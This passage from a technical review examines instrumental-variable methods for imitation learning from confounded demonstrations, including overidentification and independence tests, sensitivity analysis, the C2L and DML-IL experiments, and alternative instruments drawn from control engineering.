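When there are more instruments than coefficients, the imitator can check the instruments against each other. Sargan (1958) and Hansen (1982) developed tests for this, called *overidentification tests*. Suppose the imitator estimates one gain with two past states as instruments. It fits the gain using both states, then regresses the residuals on them. If both instruments are valid, they should not predict the residuals, and the sample size times the $R^2$ of this regression should exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time.

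When each shock disturbs three actions, using $s_{t-1}$ as the instrument gives an estimated gain of −0.34, while using $s_{t-2}$ gives −0.5. A test needs about 47 flights to have a 50% chance of detecting this difference. The test result doesn't identify which estimate is wrong, but an older state can share only older shocks with the current action, which is a reason to trust $s_{t-2}$ more.

It would be natural to keep moving back until the lags agree. Under the slow wind, however, they agree ever more closely on the wrong gain of −0.2:

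| Pair of instruments | Estimated gains | Flights for an even chance of detecting disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| $s_{t-1}$ and $s_{t-2}$ | −0.13 and −0.16 | about 135 |
| $s_{t-5}$ and $s_{t-6}$ | −0.191 and −0.195 | nearly 60,000 |

Overidentification tests look for differences between the instruments' biases, and here the biases are nearly equal.

Arellano and Bond's check, which looks for correlation among the leftover errors, has the same weakness. With the wrong gain of −0.2, the leftover errors have a correlation of 0.5 one step apart and 0.03 five steps apart. They look like the effect of a short-lived wind because they match the disturbances under which a slower expert, with that gain, could have produced the same log.

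### The independence test in C2L

Zeng and colleagues built C2L around a test that can examine one past state at a time. For a candidate instrument $s_k$, they define the residual

$$R = a_t - l(s_t),$$

where $l$ is a nonzero function chosen so that $E[R \mid s_k] = 0$. In other words, $l$ is the policy that the imitator would learn with this instrument. The average residual is zero at every value of $s_k$ whether or not $s_k$ is valid, so the average is no use as a test. C2L instead checks whether $R$ is fully *independent* of $s_k$, which also requires its spread and the rest of its distribution to be the same at every $s_k$.

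A valid instrument should pass the test, as Guo and colleagues, three of whom also worked on C2L, prove for a general additive model. They assume the completeness condition, which makes $l$ unique. Then $l$ must be the true policy, so the residual is the disturbance alone, which is independent of a valid instrument. The corresponding theorem for C2L also needs this condition but does not mention it. Without completeness, $l$ could be one of the false policies that also satisfy the moment restriction, and its errors might make a valid instrument fail.

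Whether an invalid instrument fails the test depends on the distribution of the noise. Zeng and colleagues prove that every candidate passes in a linear system with Gaussian shocks, because $l$ has already removed any correlation between $R$ and $s_k$, and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. In the three-shock example, $s_{t-1}$ therefore passes however many flights there are, even though it gives the wrong gain of −0.34. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the invalid instrument passes even though it gives an estimate of about 1.77 when the true effect is 1.

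This changes when the shocks are non-Gaussian. By the Darmois-Skitovich theorem, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. In the three-shock example, the residual from $s_{t-1}$ and the state $s_{t-1}$ share the shock $u_{t-2}$ and all older ones. The contributions of these shocks to the covariance cancel, so the residual and the state are uncorrelated, but they are still dependent.

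Suppose the shocks are mostly small pushes to the left with an occasional strong push to the right (a mean-zero shifted exponential distribution). A drone that was far to the right one step ago has often just received a strong push. That push still affects its actions, by an amount that $s_{t-1}$ does not fully determine, so the residual varies more among these drones. The squared residual has a correlation of about 0.11 with the earlier position, and a test using only this correlation would need about 290 flights to have a 50% chance of detecting it. The overidentification test needed 47 flights and did not require skewed shocks, but it did require a second instrument.

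Zeng and colleagues conclude that in linear systems with some non-Gaussian noise, either in the confounder or in the dynamics, a past state passes the test if and only if it is valid. They expect non-Gaussian noise to be common because of Cramér's theorem, by which a sum of independent parts is exactly Gaussian only if each part is. However, a sum of many small gusts can be close to Gaussian even if no single gust is, and the test would then have very little power.

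The "if and only if" also relies on the expert responding only to the current state. Guo and colleagues show that in linear models the test can't detect a failure of exclusion, whatever the distribution of the noise. The pilot who feels each jolt and steers against it by 0.2 times its size illustrates this. With the logged jolt $b_{t-1}$ as the instrument, the estimated gain is −0.7, and the residual is

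$$a_t + 0.7\,s_t = 0.2\,(s_t - b_{t-1}) + u_t + u_{t-1}.$$

Subtracting the jolt from the position leaves only what happened before the jolt, so the residual is independent of the jolt and the invalid instrument passes the test. *Semi-Instrumental Variables* (2013) finds that nonlinear additive models rule out some direct effects of the instrument on the outcome, but not all. The data can still be compatible with a valid instrument if the direct effect is a linear function of the instrument's effect on the input, as it is here.

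### The condition for nonlinear systems

Nonlinearity can help detect an invalid instrument even when every shock is Gaussian, because applying a curved function to a Gaussian variable makes it non-Gaussian. When Guo and colleagues changed their linear example so that the confounder entered the instrument through an exponential function, the invalid instrument failed the test.

For the general nonlinear case, Zeng and colleagues assume that

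$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p(R, s_k)}{\partial R\,\partial s_k} \neq 0$$

whenever $l$ differs from the true policy. If $R$ and $s_k$ are independent, their joint density is a product, its logarithm is a sum of one term for each variable, and the mixed derivative is zero everywhere. The condition thus excludes any case in which a wrong policy leaves an independent residual.

This condition is close to assuming the conclusion, because it guarantees that the test detects invalid instruments by ruling out the ones it would miss. Guo and colleagues call their version a natural condition to expect, and it may well hold in most nonlinear systems. But an imitator cannot check it without knowing the true policy. In a system that is nearly linear and nearly Gaussian, the condition may also hold while the dependence is too weak to detect.

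### Searching for the right lag

C2L tests $s_{t-1}$ first, then $s_{t-2}$ and so on, up to a chosen maximum lag. It returns the first state for which the test does not reject independence from the residual. (The printed algorithm estimates the residual once, before this search, but $l$ depends on the candidate, so each candidate needs its own residual.) The test uses the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion*, which compares pairs of observations. If observations with similar past states also tend to have similar residuals, the variables are dependent.

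Zeng and colleagues tested the search in three simulated tasks, a lunar lander and two walking robots, where they knew the correct lag. They varied the number of expert trajectories from 10 to 50, the duration of the noise from 3 to 7 steps, and its distribution (Gaussian, uniform, gamma, exponential, lognormal, beta or Laplace). The search ended up choosing the correct state more than 80 per cent of the time for every distribution, and about 90 per cent of the time in the two walking tasks. With enough trajectories, accuracy was similar for all durations.

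These results are better than the linear theory would suggest, since the default noise was Gaussian. The simulators are nonlinear, which may be why the test works there. In the lunar lander, accuracy was somewhat more sensitive to non-Gaussian noise, although the test requires such noise in a linear system. The accuracy figures do not distinguish stopping too early, which biases the policy, from stopping too late, which only weakens the instrument.

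Stopping too early is the greater danger because the search treats a failure to reject as evidence of validity. With little data, the test rarely rejects, so the search stops at $s_{t-1}$, the candidate most likely to share a shock with the current action. In a linear Gaussian system, a test at the 5 per cent significance level stops the search there about 95 per cent of the time, however much data there is.

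When noise lasts longer, the search also has more chances to stop early. If each shock disturbs seven actions, the search has to reject five invalid states before it reaches a valid one. Suppose the test rejects each invalid state 90 per cent of the time and wrongly rejects the valid one 5 per cent of the time. If these outcomes were independent, the search would find the correct lag in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent when each shock disturbs three actions. For the search to reach the reported accuracy, the test must have been considerably more powerful than this, or its errors must have tended to occur together.

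The usual significance levels are also harder to interpret here, because standard versions of the test assume independent observations. Neighbouring steps of a flight share shocks, which can make the test reject too often. Taking one observation from each flight would avoid this but would leave only 50 observations, which would rarely be enough.

An imitator can reduce the risk of stopping early by using a higher significance level, such as 20 per cent, or by going a step or two beyond the first state that passes. Neither precaution helps with the slow wind. As the lag grows, the residual becomes more like the other expert's disturbance, which halves in strength at each step, so the residual's dependence on the past state soon becomes too weak to detect. The search then stops and returns a gain close to −0.2. Non-Gaussian shocks make no difference, since the two experts produce the same log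 whatever the distribution of the shocks. C2L's theorems exclude this case by assuming that every shock disappears after a fixed number of steps.

### A general impossibility result

Gunsilius (2018), in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*, proves a conjecture Pearl made in 1995. Suppose the outcome can be any function of the input and hidden noise, and the input can be any function of the instrument and hidden noise. If the input is continuous, a model with a valid instrument can reproduce every possible joint distribution of the recorded variables, so no test can reject an invalid instrument more often than a valid one, even with unlimited data.

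The proof constructs dynamics in which, for any given noise, different past states lead to different current states, so the noise and the current state together determine the past state. An action that depends directly on the past state can therefore be rewritten as a function of the current state and the noise, which is what a valid instrument requires. Gunsilius builds these dynamics by cutting the possible values into ever smaller pieces and rearranging them, so the resulting function jumps in many places.

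When the input has only a few values, this construction isn't possible, and the data can show that an instrument is invalid. In the earlier driving example, route A implied a probability of braking near an obstacle between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose that on route B drivers are near an obstacle 50 per cent of the time, and are both near one and braking 5 per cent of the time. The probability would also have to lie between 0.05 and 0.55. The two ranges don't overlap, so the route cannot be a valid instrument. Pearl's *instrumental inequality* of 1995 gives the general form of this contradiction.

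Real drones do not jump as they do in Gunsilius's construction, and he shows that ruling out such jumps is enough to make validity testable in principle. If nearby past states must lead to nearby current states and actions, a sudden jump in the data at one past state would be evidence against the instrument. Requiring the functions to be monotone has a similar effect. However, he expects tests based on these restrictions alone to have little power, because they would detect only extreme violations.

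Shao and colleagues likewise write that the noise horizon "generally cannot be definitively verified using empirical data", so the user of DML-IL has to supply an upper bound. Zeng and colleagues, on the other hand, claim to identify valid instruments from purely observational data. The two positions are compatible because C2L assumes much more than Gunsilius allows:

| Assumptions | What the recordings can reveal about validity |
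|---|---|
| Continuous state, any functions | Nothing |
| Continuous or monotone functions | Extreme violations |
| Linear system, Gaussian shocks | Disagreement between two instruments, but nothing about one alone |
| Linear system, some non-Gaussian shocks | Shocks shared by the instrument and the current action, but no direct effects |
| Additive noise, nonlinear functions, completeness and the derivative condition | Both kinds of violation |

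The last three rows concern what unlimited data could show. One can infer the horizon from a passed test only by also assuming that the noise ends, and that assumption has to come from knowledge of the wind or the brakes.

### Allowing for an imperfect instrument

When validity can't be established, the imitator can estimate how much the answer would change if the instrument were slightly invalid. Conley, Hansen and Rossi proposed this kind of *sensitivity analysis* in 2012. They allow the instrument a direct effect $\gamma$ on the outcome and let the analyst choose a plausible range for it. Each value of $\gamma$ gives a corrected estimate and a confidence interval, and the result is the union of these intervals. An analyst who considers some values more plausible than others can use a probability distribution for $\gamma$ instead.

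In the two-shock example, the previous position has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3 with the current one. The corrected gain is therefore

$$\theta(\gamma) = -0.5 - \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma.$$

If $\gamma$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the gain lies between about −0.63 and −0.37, before sampling error. The clone's gain of −0.25 would be correct only if $\gamma$ were about −0.19, meaning that the pilot removed 0.19 metres for every metre of the *previous* distance. Someone who knows how pilots fly can judge whether that is plausible. With $s_{t-3}$ as the instrument, the same range for $\gamma$ gives gains from about −1.03 to 0.03, because a weak instrument magnifies any violation.

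The same method works for noise that lasts too long if the analyst sets a range for the covariance between the instrument and the current disturbance. For the slow wind, with the disturbance's variance set to 1, this covariance is about 1.07. Allowing covariances from 0 to 1.1 gives gains from −0.51 to −0.13, which include both the expert's −0.5 and the slower expert's −0.2. The range of gains is this wide because the log doesn't contain enough information to narrow it.

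A neural policy has no single coefficient to correct, but one can retrain it with different lags. Shao and colleagues did this for DML-IL in two simulations where the noise had a horizon of 10 steps. The disturbance was the average of the last 10 random draws, so its correlation with the disturbance $j$ steps earlier was $1 - j/10$. They ran the algorithm with assumed horizons from 1 to 10:

| Assumed horizon | Correlation of disturbances that far apart | Average reward, half-cheetah | Average reward, ticket pricing |
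|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In the simulated half-cheetah task, the reward held up under a substantial violation, then fell by half when the assumed horizon went from 6 to 5. In ticket pricing, the reward fell steadily from the first step. The half-cheetah rewards had standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.31, so the small differences at the top of that column mean little. An imitator with only recordings couldn't produce such a table, because measuring the reward requires running the policy. It could still compare the actions of policies trained with different lags, though agreement between distant lags would prove little.

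## How well have these methods worked in experiments?

The experiments on DoubIL, ResiduIL, C2L and DML-IL all use simulators, because researchers cannot tell from recordings alone how far an imitator's actions are from those the expert intended. The researchers write or train an expert, add persistent noise to its actions and train the imitator on the noisy recordings. They then compare the imitator's actions with the intended ones, which they know, and run the imitator in the simulator to measure how much reward it earns.

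| | Swamy and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Lunar lander, half-cheetah, ant | The same three | Ticket pricing, ant, half-cheetah, hopper |
| Noise in each action | Sum of two Gaussian shocks | Shocks lasting three steps by default | Average of the last 1 to 20 Gaussian draws |
| Hidden knowledge of the expert | None | None | Season or target speed |
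| Compared with | Cloning | Cloning, DoubIL, ResiduIL | Cloning, cloning on histories, ResiduIL |
| Repetitions | 4 runs | 5 random seeds | Not stated |

### The 2022 experiments

In the lunar lander task, a spacecraft fires its engines to land on a pad. Swamy and colleagues trained an expert by reinforcement learning, then added a fresh shock and the previous step's shock to each of its actions. They removed the lander's legs because the position of the leg joints is missing from the recorded state. They also removed the simulator's own random disturbances and kept the ground the same in every run. They made these simplifications for convenience, but the changes also make the recorded state complete, which the theory assumes.

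Both methods came closer to the intended actions than cloning did, even on states from flights without noise, for which the theory gives no simple guarantee. On the two walking robots, both methods beat cloning on every measure and nearly matched the expert's reward once they had enough data.

The direction of these results is clear, but their exact size is hard to determine because the paper shows curves with standard errors from four runs and gives no table of errors or rewards. In the abstract, Swamy and colleagues claim only that their methods "compare favorably to behavioral cloning on simulated control tasks". Anyone who needs exact values can rerun the notebooks for all three tasks, which Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues released in *CausIL*.

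In the lunar lander, the methods' advantage over cloning was greatest with little data, which doesn't fit the theory well. If the methods did better only because they remove bias, we would expect their advantage to grow with more data, because cloning's bias remains while an instrument's extra sampling error shrinks. In the one-dimensional example with $n$ independent triples of past state, state and action, the squared error of the gain is roughly $0.06 + 0.44/n$ for cloning and $0.89/n$ with the instrument. The instrument gives the smaller error from about eight triples onward, and the difference then grows.

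So something else probably helped when data were scarce. DoubIL trains on newly simulated states, which are more varied than cloning's inputs and carry some information about the physics. In the lander task, ResiduIL trained for the same 50,000 steps as cloning but at a sixth of the learning rate, which may have made it fit the noise less closely. Swamy and colleagues did not test either explanation. A more carefully regularized cloning baseline would have been useful.

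### When a shock lasts three actions

Zeng and colleagues first changed only the duration of the noise in the 2022 setup, so that each shock disturbed three consecutive actions instead of two. They report that the existing methods performed significantly worse. The theory predicts this, because one shock now affects both the previous state and the current action. In the one-dimensional example, the mean squared difference from the intended action rises from 0 to 0.19 with the previous state as the instrument, and from 0.25 to 0.85 for cloning.

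The reward would fall even for a perfect imitator, though, because adding a third shock makes the noise larger as well as more persistent, and Zeng and colleagues don't mention rescaling it. In the example, the third shock raises the variance of the expert's state from 4 to 7.3. The error in the actions is therefore better evidence than the reward that the instrument has failed.

In the main comparison, both versions of C2L had lower errors and higher rewards than cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL in all three tasks. The advantage was again largest with few demonstrations.

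This comparison mostly measures the value of choosing the right lag. The offline version of C2L solves the same game as ResiduIL but uses a different past state as the instrument. The 2022 methods use the previous state by default, which is not a valid instrument here. The comparison doesn't include a version of ResiduIL with the correct lag set by hand, which would have shown how much worse C2L performs when its test picks the wrong state, as it does in up to a fifth of cases.

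### Why does C2L also win without confounding?

Zeng and colleagues also report that C2L does significantly better than every baseline in "unconfounded" versions of the three tasks. Removing confounding cannot explain this advantage, because these versions have none. Cloning should be hard to beat in this setting. In the one-dimensional example, when noise lasts a single step, cloning and the instrument both converge on −0.5, but the instrument needs about four times as much data for the same precision.

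It is even harder to see why C2L would beat ResiduIL. Without persistent noise, every past state is a valid instrument, so C2L's search, which starts at the previous state, should normally stop there. The offline version of C2L is then the same as ResiduIL.

The meaning of "unconfounded" may explain C2L's advantage. The main text doesn't specify whether Zeng and colleagues removed the noise from the demonstrations or only from the test environment. They may have removed it only from the test environment, as Swamy and colleagues did in one of their lunar lander tests. The baselines would then have learned from confounded data, and C2L would be expected to outperform them.

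If the demonstrations were clean too, the advantage must come from something other than the choice of instrument, such as the network settings or chance differences among five seeds. Zeng and colleagues add that most methods converged in the two walking tasks with 50 demonstrations, and that the gap was widest with few demonstrations. If they mean that the methods reached similar levels, the advantage seems more likely to come from one of these other sources, because bias from confounding would not shrink with more data.

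### Noise combined with expert knowledge

DML-IL (Shao et al., ICLR 2026) was tested with both noise and information that only the expert could see. Each imitator learned from 40 demonstrations of 500 steps, then ran for 50 test episodes of the same length with the noise still present. Rewards are scaled so that the expert scores 1 without noise and a random policy scores 0.

Shao and colleagues varied the noise horizon from 1 to 20 steps. They rescaled the draws to keep the noise the same size at every horizon, which makes the effect of duration easier to isolate than in the C2L test.

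One baseline, BC-SEQ, clones the expert using past states as well as the current one. Another is a version of ResiduIL that uses the old history $h_{t-k}$ as its instrument but learns a policy based only on the current state. Shao and colleagues report that in all four tasks, DML-IL earned the most reward, ResiduIL came next, and both forms of cloning failed. In ticket pricing, cloning earned little more than a random policy.

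In the ant, half-cheetah and hopper tasks, the robot had to match a target speed that changed during the run and was not recorded. Shao and colleagues attribute ResiduIL's lower reward to its lack of access to the target. By their equations, this need not reduce the reward much. The target averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.31, and the penalty is the squared difference between the actual speed and the target. A robot that always ran at speed 1 would lose about 0.1 per step, compared with a bonus of 1 for staying in a healthy posture. If ResiduIL's shortfall was larger than that, it must also have failed to hold the average speed. One possible reason is that the expert's recorded speed is normally close to the target, so a policy without memory may learn to keep whatever speed it already has.

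DML-IL's moment restriction cannot explain its advantage over BC-SEQ, because cloning on the full history, as BC-SEQ does, satisfies that restriction exactly. Many policies satisfy it, so the advantage must come from how DML-IL's training selects among them.

DML-IL's reward fell as the horizon grew, and in ticket pricing it was close to ResiduIL's at 20 steps. Shao and colleagues say this is because a history ending 20 steps ago contains little information about the current season. But DML-IL's policy also receives the 20 most recent states, so their explanation works only if the trained policy makes little use of those states. That happens if training pairs each action with a separately generated history. In that case, DML-IL may avoid the noise by largely ignoring recent events, which is reasonable when the hidden variable changes slowly.

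### A price that does not affect profit

The ticket-pricing task has a peculiarity that limits what it can show. Its printed equations are

$$s_t = \text{sign}(s_{t-1})\,u_t^o - u_t^\varepsilon, \qquad a_t = \text{clip}(-s_t/u_t^o,\,-1,\,1) + 10\,u_t^\varepsilon,$$

where $s_t$ is the profit, $a_t$ the price, $u_t^o$ the season and $u_t^\varepsilon$ the operating cost. (The original has no time index on the $s$ inside the sign function, but it can hardly be anything other than the previous profit.) The clip function keeps the expert's intended action between −1 and 1.

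The action does not appear in the equation for the state. The imitator's price therefore has no effect on the next profit, and its mistakes never lead it into unfamiliar states. As printed, the task is an ordinary regression problem with a hidden variable and doesn't test control, though the code may differ from the equations. The appendix also doesn't define the reward, so the reward figures for this task are hard to interpret.

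The equations also put ResiduIL at a disadvantage. With a horizon of 1, a positive and a negative season are equally likely at any given profit, and they call for opposite actions, so the best prediction of the intended action from the current profit is zero. Any response to profit that plain cloning learns therefore comes from the noise. A cost increase lowers the profit and raises the price, so the clone sets a price of roughly −4.8 times the profit. ResiduIL can improve on this only by learning not to respond to profit. Its lower score shows that memory is essential in this task, but is little evidence of which algorithm handles the noise better.

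### The wrong horizon

The most informative DML-IL experiment is the one described earlier in which the method was given the wrong horizon, because users will rarely know the correct horizon. In the half-cheetah task, the reward held up until the supplied horizon was lowered from 6 to 5, while in ticket pricing the reward fell from the first reduction.

Shao and colleagues report that the half-cheetah result stays within 5 per cent of the result at the correct setting for inputs down to 6. But in their table, the result at an input of 7 is 0.668, which is 7 per cent lower than at the correct setting. The difference is well within one standard deviation, though they do not say whether the standard deviations come from repeated training or from the test episodes of a single policy.

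The results for the two tasks may differ in shape because the action is missing from the pricing equations. If profit does not respond to price, a somewhat worse policy earns somewhat less at every step. A running robot can correct small errors as it goes, so it may do well until the errors are large enough to ruin its gait. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which instruments also caused little bias up to a threshold and a large bias beyond it.

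The test changes the policy's memory as well as the validity of the instrument. The policy network receives the latest $k+3$ states, so lowering the input $k$ from 10 to 1 cuts its memory from 13 states to 4. Part of the lost reward could come from having less information about the season or the target speed. This is probably not the main cause, since DML-IL did best in ticket pricing when the true horizon was 1 and it had the same four states. Changing the instrument while keeping the memory fixed would show how much of the loss comes from the shorter memory.

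### Other solvers on the same problem

Shao and colleagues also tried two other solvers in place of the core of DML-IL: the adversarial DeepGMM and DFIV (from *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression*). In ticket pricing, DFIV did well and beat ResiduIL, but DeepGMM did not. On the ant task, which has 28 state variables and 8 action variables, both failed, with errors only slightly below those of behavioral cloning.

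Shao and colleagues blame the many dimensions and unstable training. In DFIV, each of the two networks changes the other's training target, and adversarial training is known to be difficult. However, instability can't fully explain the result, because ResiduIL also uses adversarial training and did reduce the effect of the noise in the ant task.

The difference may come from what the policies use as input. ResiduIL's policy used only the current state. If DFIV and DeepGMM searched for a policy that uses the whole history, as DML-IL does, then the policy BC-SEQ learns by cloning from histories was among the correct solutions. Returning something close to that policy would explain why both methods had errors close to BC-SEQ's on the ant, and better optimization would not have helped. Running DeepGMM with a policy that uses only the current state would show whether this or unstable training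 was the cause.

### What the simulations leave untested

In all three papers, the researchers generated the noise, added it to the action and made it end after a fixed number of steps. The methods should work under these assumptions. The experiments therefore show that neural networks can often make use of a past state when the theory predicts they should, which was not obvious in advance because the games are hard to train. They don't show how often real disturbances meet the assumptions. None of the experiments included a slow wind that fades without ending, although in the one-dimensional example such a wind can make the estimate wrong whichever lag is used. The wrong-horizon test comes closest, but its noise still ended after 10 steps.

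The size of the noise also varied widely. In the half-cheetah task, Swamy and colleagues gave each shock a standard deviation of 3, so the two shocks in an action have a combined standard deviation of about 4.2. Shao and colleagues used a disturbance to the action with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard versions of both simulators accept only actions between −1 and 1. If Swamy and colleagues kept that limit, their noise would have pushed more than four fifths of the executed actions to one of the limits. Results from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same robot.

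Instrumental variable methods may also do worse on longer tasks, for reasons unrelated to noise. Tagor and colleagues studied confounded imitation in simulated mazes, using a causal diagram rather than instruments to choose safe inputs. Cloning with those inputs reached 89 per cent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71 per cent in a large one and 31 per cent when a humanoid robot had to walk for more than 1,000 steps. They attribute the decline to compounding errors under covariate shift. An imitator that uses an instrument to learn the right policy, but only on the expert's states, faces the same risk.

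None of the three papers on instruments reports a test on human demonstrations, driving logs or a physical robot. Human demonstrators would introduce difficulties that the trained experts don't, such as delayed reactions, which violate the exclusion condition. The results would also be harder to score, because researchers can't observe what a human driver intended.

Shared autonomy offers a way around the scoring problem because the system can log both the operator's command and the adjusted action it executes. Researchers could train an imitator on the executed actions alone, then compare its policy with the commands. The adjustments would be real, so the researchers would not choose their duration or form.

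## What besides past states can serve as an instrument?

Past states are convenient instruments because every log contains them, but a slowly changing wind can affect both the past position and the current action. Any recorded variable, not just a past state, can serve as an instrument if it affects the current state, is independent of the disturbance, and does not directly affect the expert's choice.

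### A recorded push

Suppose someone gives the drone a random push $w_t$ at every step and logs it:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t + w_t, \qquad a_t = -0.5\,s_t + v_t.$$

The pushes have variance 1 and are independent of one another and of the wind. The disturbance $v_t$ is the slow wind from before, which keeps 80 per cent of its strength at each step, and it also has variance 1. The latest push is a valid instrument for the same reasons as the logged bumps in the earlier example, and the ratio is

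$$\frac{\text{Cov}(a_t, w_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(s_t, w_{t-1})} = \frac{-0.5}{1} = -0.5.$$

The ratio does not depend on how long the wind lasts. It is still −0.5 when the wind stays constant for a whole flight, the case in which the estimates from past states fell close to zero.

Without a record of the pushes, cloning on these flights would give a gain of −0.2, and using any past state as an instrument would give the same wrong value, so comparing these estimates would not reveal the error. A record of only the direction of each push is enough, since the ratio still comes out at −0.5.

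A fresh push also works for the pilot who reacts with a delay and intends $-0.5\,s_t - 0.1\,s_{t-1}$. The latest push affects $s_t$ but not $s_{t-1}$, so the ratio gives the correct coefficient for the current position. The previous push then gives the equation for the other coefficient.

The main drawback is that the pushes disrupt the drone's flight. Pushes of variance 1 raise the variance of its position from 3.1 to 4.4. With one observation from each of $n$ flights, the standard error of the gain is about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.1 for 100 flights. Halving the size of the pushes would disrupt the drone less but quadruple the number of flights needed for the same precision. Sobolic and colleagues describe the same trade-off in control engineering, where adding an auxiliary signal to the control input improves the estimates but disrupts the system's performance.

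Small pushes also provide little information about the detailed shape of a nonlinear policy. With Gaussian pushes and wind, the latest push has a 0.47 correlation with the position. An error shaped like the fifth-degree Hermite polynomial is then about 42 times as large as its projected error, compared with 4.2 times for the past state in the two-shock example. Exclusion fails, as with the bumps, if the pilot feels the pushes and steers against them, but a remote pilot who sees only the drone's position cannot do this.

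### Random starting positions

Someone could instead physically carry out the intervention $do(s)$ by placing the drone at a random position before each flight. The starting position is then independent of the wind, so the first action needs no instrument. Cloning on first actions alone gives the intended policy at the starting positions, even if that policy is nonlinear.

The starting position can serve as an instrument for later actions. The expert halves its effect at every step, so only an eighth remains after three steps. The starting position is therefore most useful early in a flight or when the pilot corrects slowly.

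Starting positions in an existing log may not be random. For example, independence fails if operators launch further upwind on windy days. Exclusion fails if the pilot remembers the launch point and steers back towards it. If the system has more state variables, such as velocity, one would also have to randomize those to learn how the expert responds to them.

### A target that the expert follows

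Many logs contain a commanded target, such as a waypoint or a desired speed. Suppose the pilot follows a target $c_t$, so that

$$a_t = -0.5\,(s_t - c_t) + v_t,$$

and nobody pushes the drone. The target moves the drone, and if someone chooses it at random, it is independent of the wind. But it also enters the pilot's choice directly, so exclusion fails.

The error can be large. Suppose the target has variance 1 and keeps 90 per cent of its value at each step, plus a random change. Using the current target as the instrument gives a ratio of about +0.11, which would make the imitator steer away from the target. The previous target is also invalid, giving about −0.005, because it predicts the current target, which the pilot is responding to. It would be valid if each step had a new, independent target, because it would have moved the drone but would no longer affect what the pilot does.

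The remedy is to include the current target as a second input, $a_t = \theta s_t + \gamma c_t + v_t$, and use both targets as instruments. Their covariances with the action give two equations:

$$0.091 = 0.818\,\theta + \gamma, \qquad -0.0045 = 0.909\,\theta + 0.9\,\gamma.$$

The solution is $\theta = -0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, however long the wind lasts. Holding the current target fixed has the same effect as adding it to the inputs. Among moments with the same current target, the older targets still differ, and they affect the action only through the drone's position.

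If the target never changes during a flight, the two equations are the same and don't determine the two coefficients. Knowing that the pilot responds only to the distance $s_t - c_t$ would leave a single coefficient, but the target still couldn't determine it once the drone has arrived, because the average distance no longer depends on the target. The target is informative only when it has changed recently.

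The conditions also depend on who sets the target and what the pilot knows. If an operator moves the target upwind to compensate for drift, the target depends on the disturbance. If the pilot can see the next few waypoints, the pilot may respond to them early, so those waypoints belong among the inputs too.

### What control engineers estimate

Control engineers faced this feedback problem long before imitation learning researchers did. They wanted to model the *plant*, the system being controlled, from data recorded while a controller was running. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) explains that safety or production requirements often prevent engineers from switching the controller off. In one of its examples, correlation-based methods return the inverse of the controller instead of the plant.

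The engineer's problem is the mirror image of the imitator's:

| | Engineer | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Function to estimate | The plant, which turns actions into states | The expert's policy, which turns states into actions |
| Confounder | A disturbance to the plant, which the controller passes on to the action | A disturbance to the action, which the plant passes on to the state |
| External instrument | A reference signal that moves the action | A recorded push that moves the state |

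For example, let the controller follow $a_t = -0.5\,s_t$ exactly, and let the two-shock wind push the drone itself, so that $s_{t+1} = s_t + b\,a_t + u_t + u_{t-1}$ with $b = 1$. Regressing the change in position on the action estimates $b$ as 0.5 instead of 1, because the controller steers against a wind that is still blowing. The imitator can still learn the controller's policy from this log, since every recorded action is −0.5 times the position.

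An external reference signal, such as a changing target, works as an instrument when an engineer wants to identify the plant. It changes the action, is independent of the wind and affects the plant only through the action. The same target fails exclusion when the aim is to learn the policy, because it affects the action directly. Anyone borrowing instruments from the engineering literature for imitation learning therefore has to check whether they were meant to identify the plant or the policy.

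*Conferencia Daniel Rivera* gives an industrial example, a refinery column called a debutanizer. A signal that switches pseudo-randomly between two levels shifts the setpoint of the fuel gas flow while the controller keeps running. Rivera also quotes Ljung's observation that good feedback makes the data less informative because it suppresses the variation one would learn from, as a good pilot does in the data an imitator learns from.

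The engineers' work on precision applies more directly to imitation learning than their choice of instrument does. Söderström and Stoica (1983) wrote a book on instrumental variable estimators, *Instrumental variable methods for system identification*. In *Instrumental variable methods for closed-loop system identification*, Gilson and Van den Hof (2005) treat the type of instrument, the number of instruments and the data filter as design choices. The best choice gives the smallest variance but requires an exact model of the noise. *Optimal instrumental variable method for closed-loop identification* develops separate versions of the method for known and unknown controllers.

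An imitator with recorded pushes could use the same kind of filter. Subtracting 0.8 times the previous step from both the action and the position gives

$$a_t - 0.8\,a_{t-1} = \theta\,(s_t - 0.8\,s_{t-1}) + e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the fresh part of the slow wind and has variance 0.36 instead of 1. With the latest push as the instrument, the gain is still −0.5, but the imitator needs only about 36 per cent as many flights for the same precision. A wrong guess at the 0.8 would cost some of this advantage without introducing bias, because the pushes are independent of the wind at every step.

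Gustavsson and colleagues also describe a plant that engineers cannot identify under one proportional controller, even if they know the controller's gain, but can identify by switching between two gains. The counterpart for an imitator is to change the plant. This could distinguish the two experts whose logs were identical earlier, one of whom leaves half of the distance at each step and the other 80 per cent. If some flights carry a load that halves the drone's response to every action, including the disturbance, and the policies and winds stay the same, the first expert leaves 75 per cent of the distance on those flights and the second leaves 90 per cent, so their logs differ. But a human pilot would probably steer harder with the load, which would spoil the comparison.

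### Costs and other instruments recorded for decisions

DeepIV used fuel cost as an instrument to estimate the effect of ticket prices on sales, but fuel cost is the confounder when an imitator wants to learn the seller's intended margin.

A partial record of costs can still provide an instrument. Suppose the log contains the airline's fuel cost but not its other costs. Subtracting today's fuel cost from today's price leaves the margin plus the other costs. Last month's fuel cost affected last month's price, and if that price affects the demand the airline sees now, last month's fuel cost can serve as the instrument. The other costs must be unrelated to fuel, and the airline must set its margin without considering fuel, which is doubtful. A better instrument might be an outside event that changes demand, provided the airline sees only the change in demand and not its cause.

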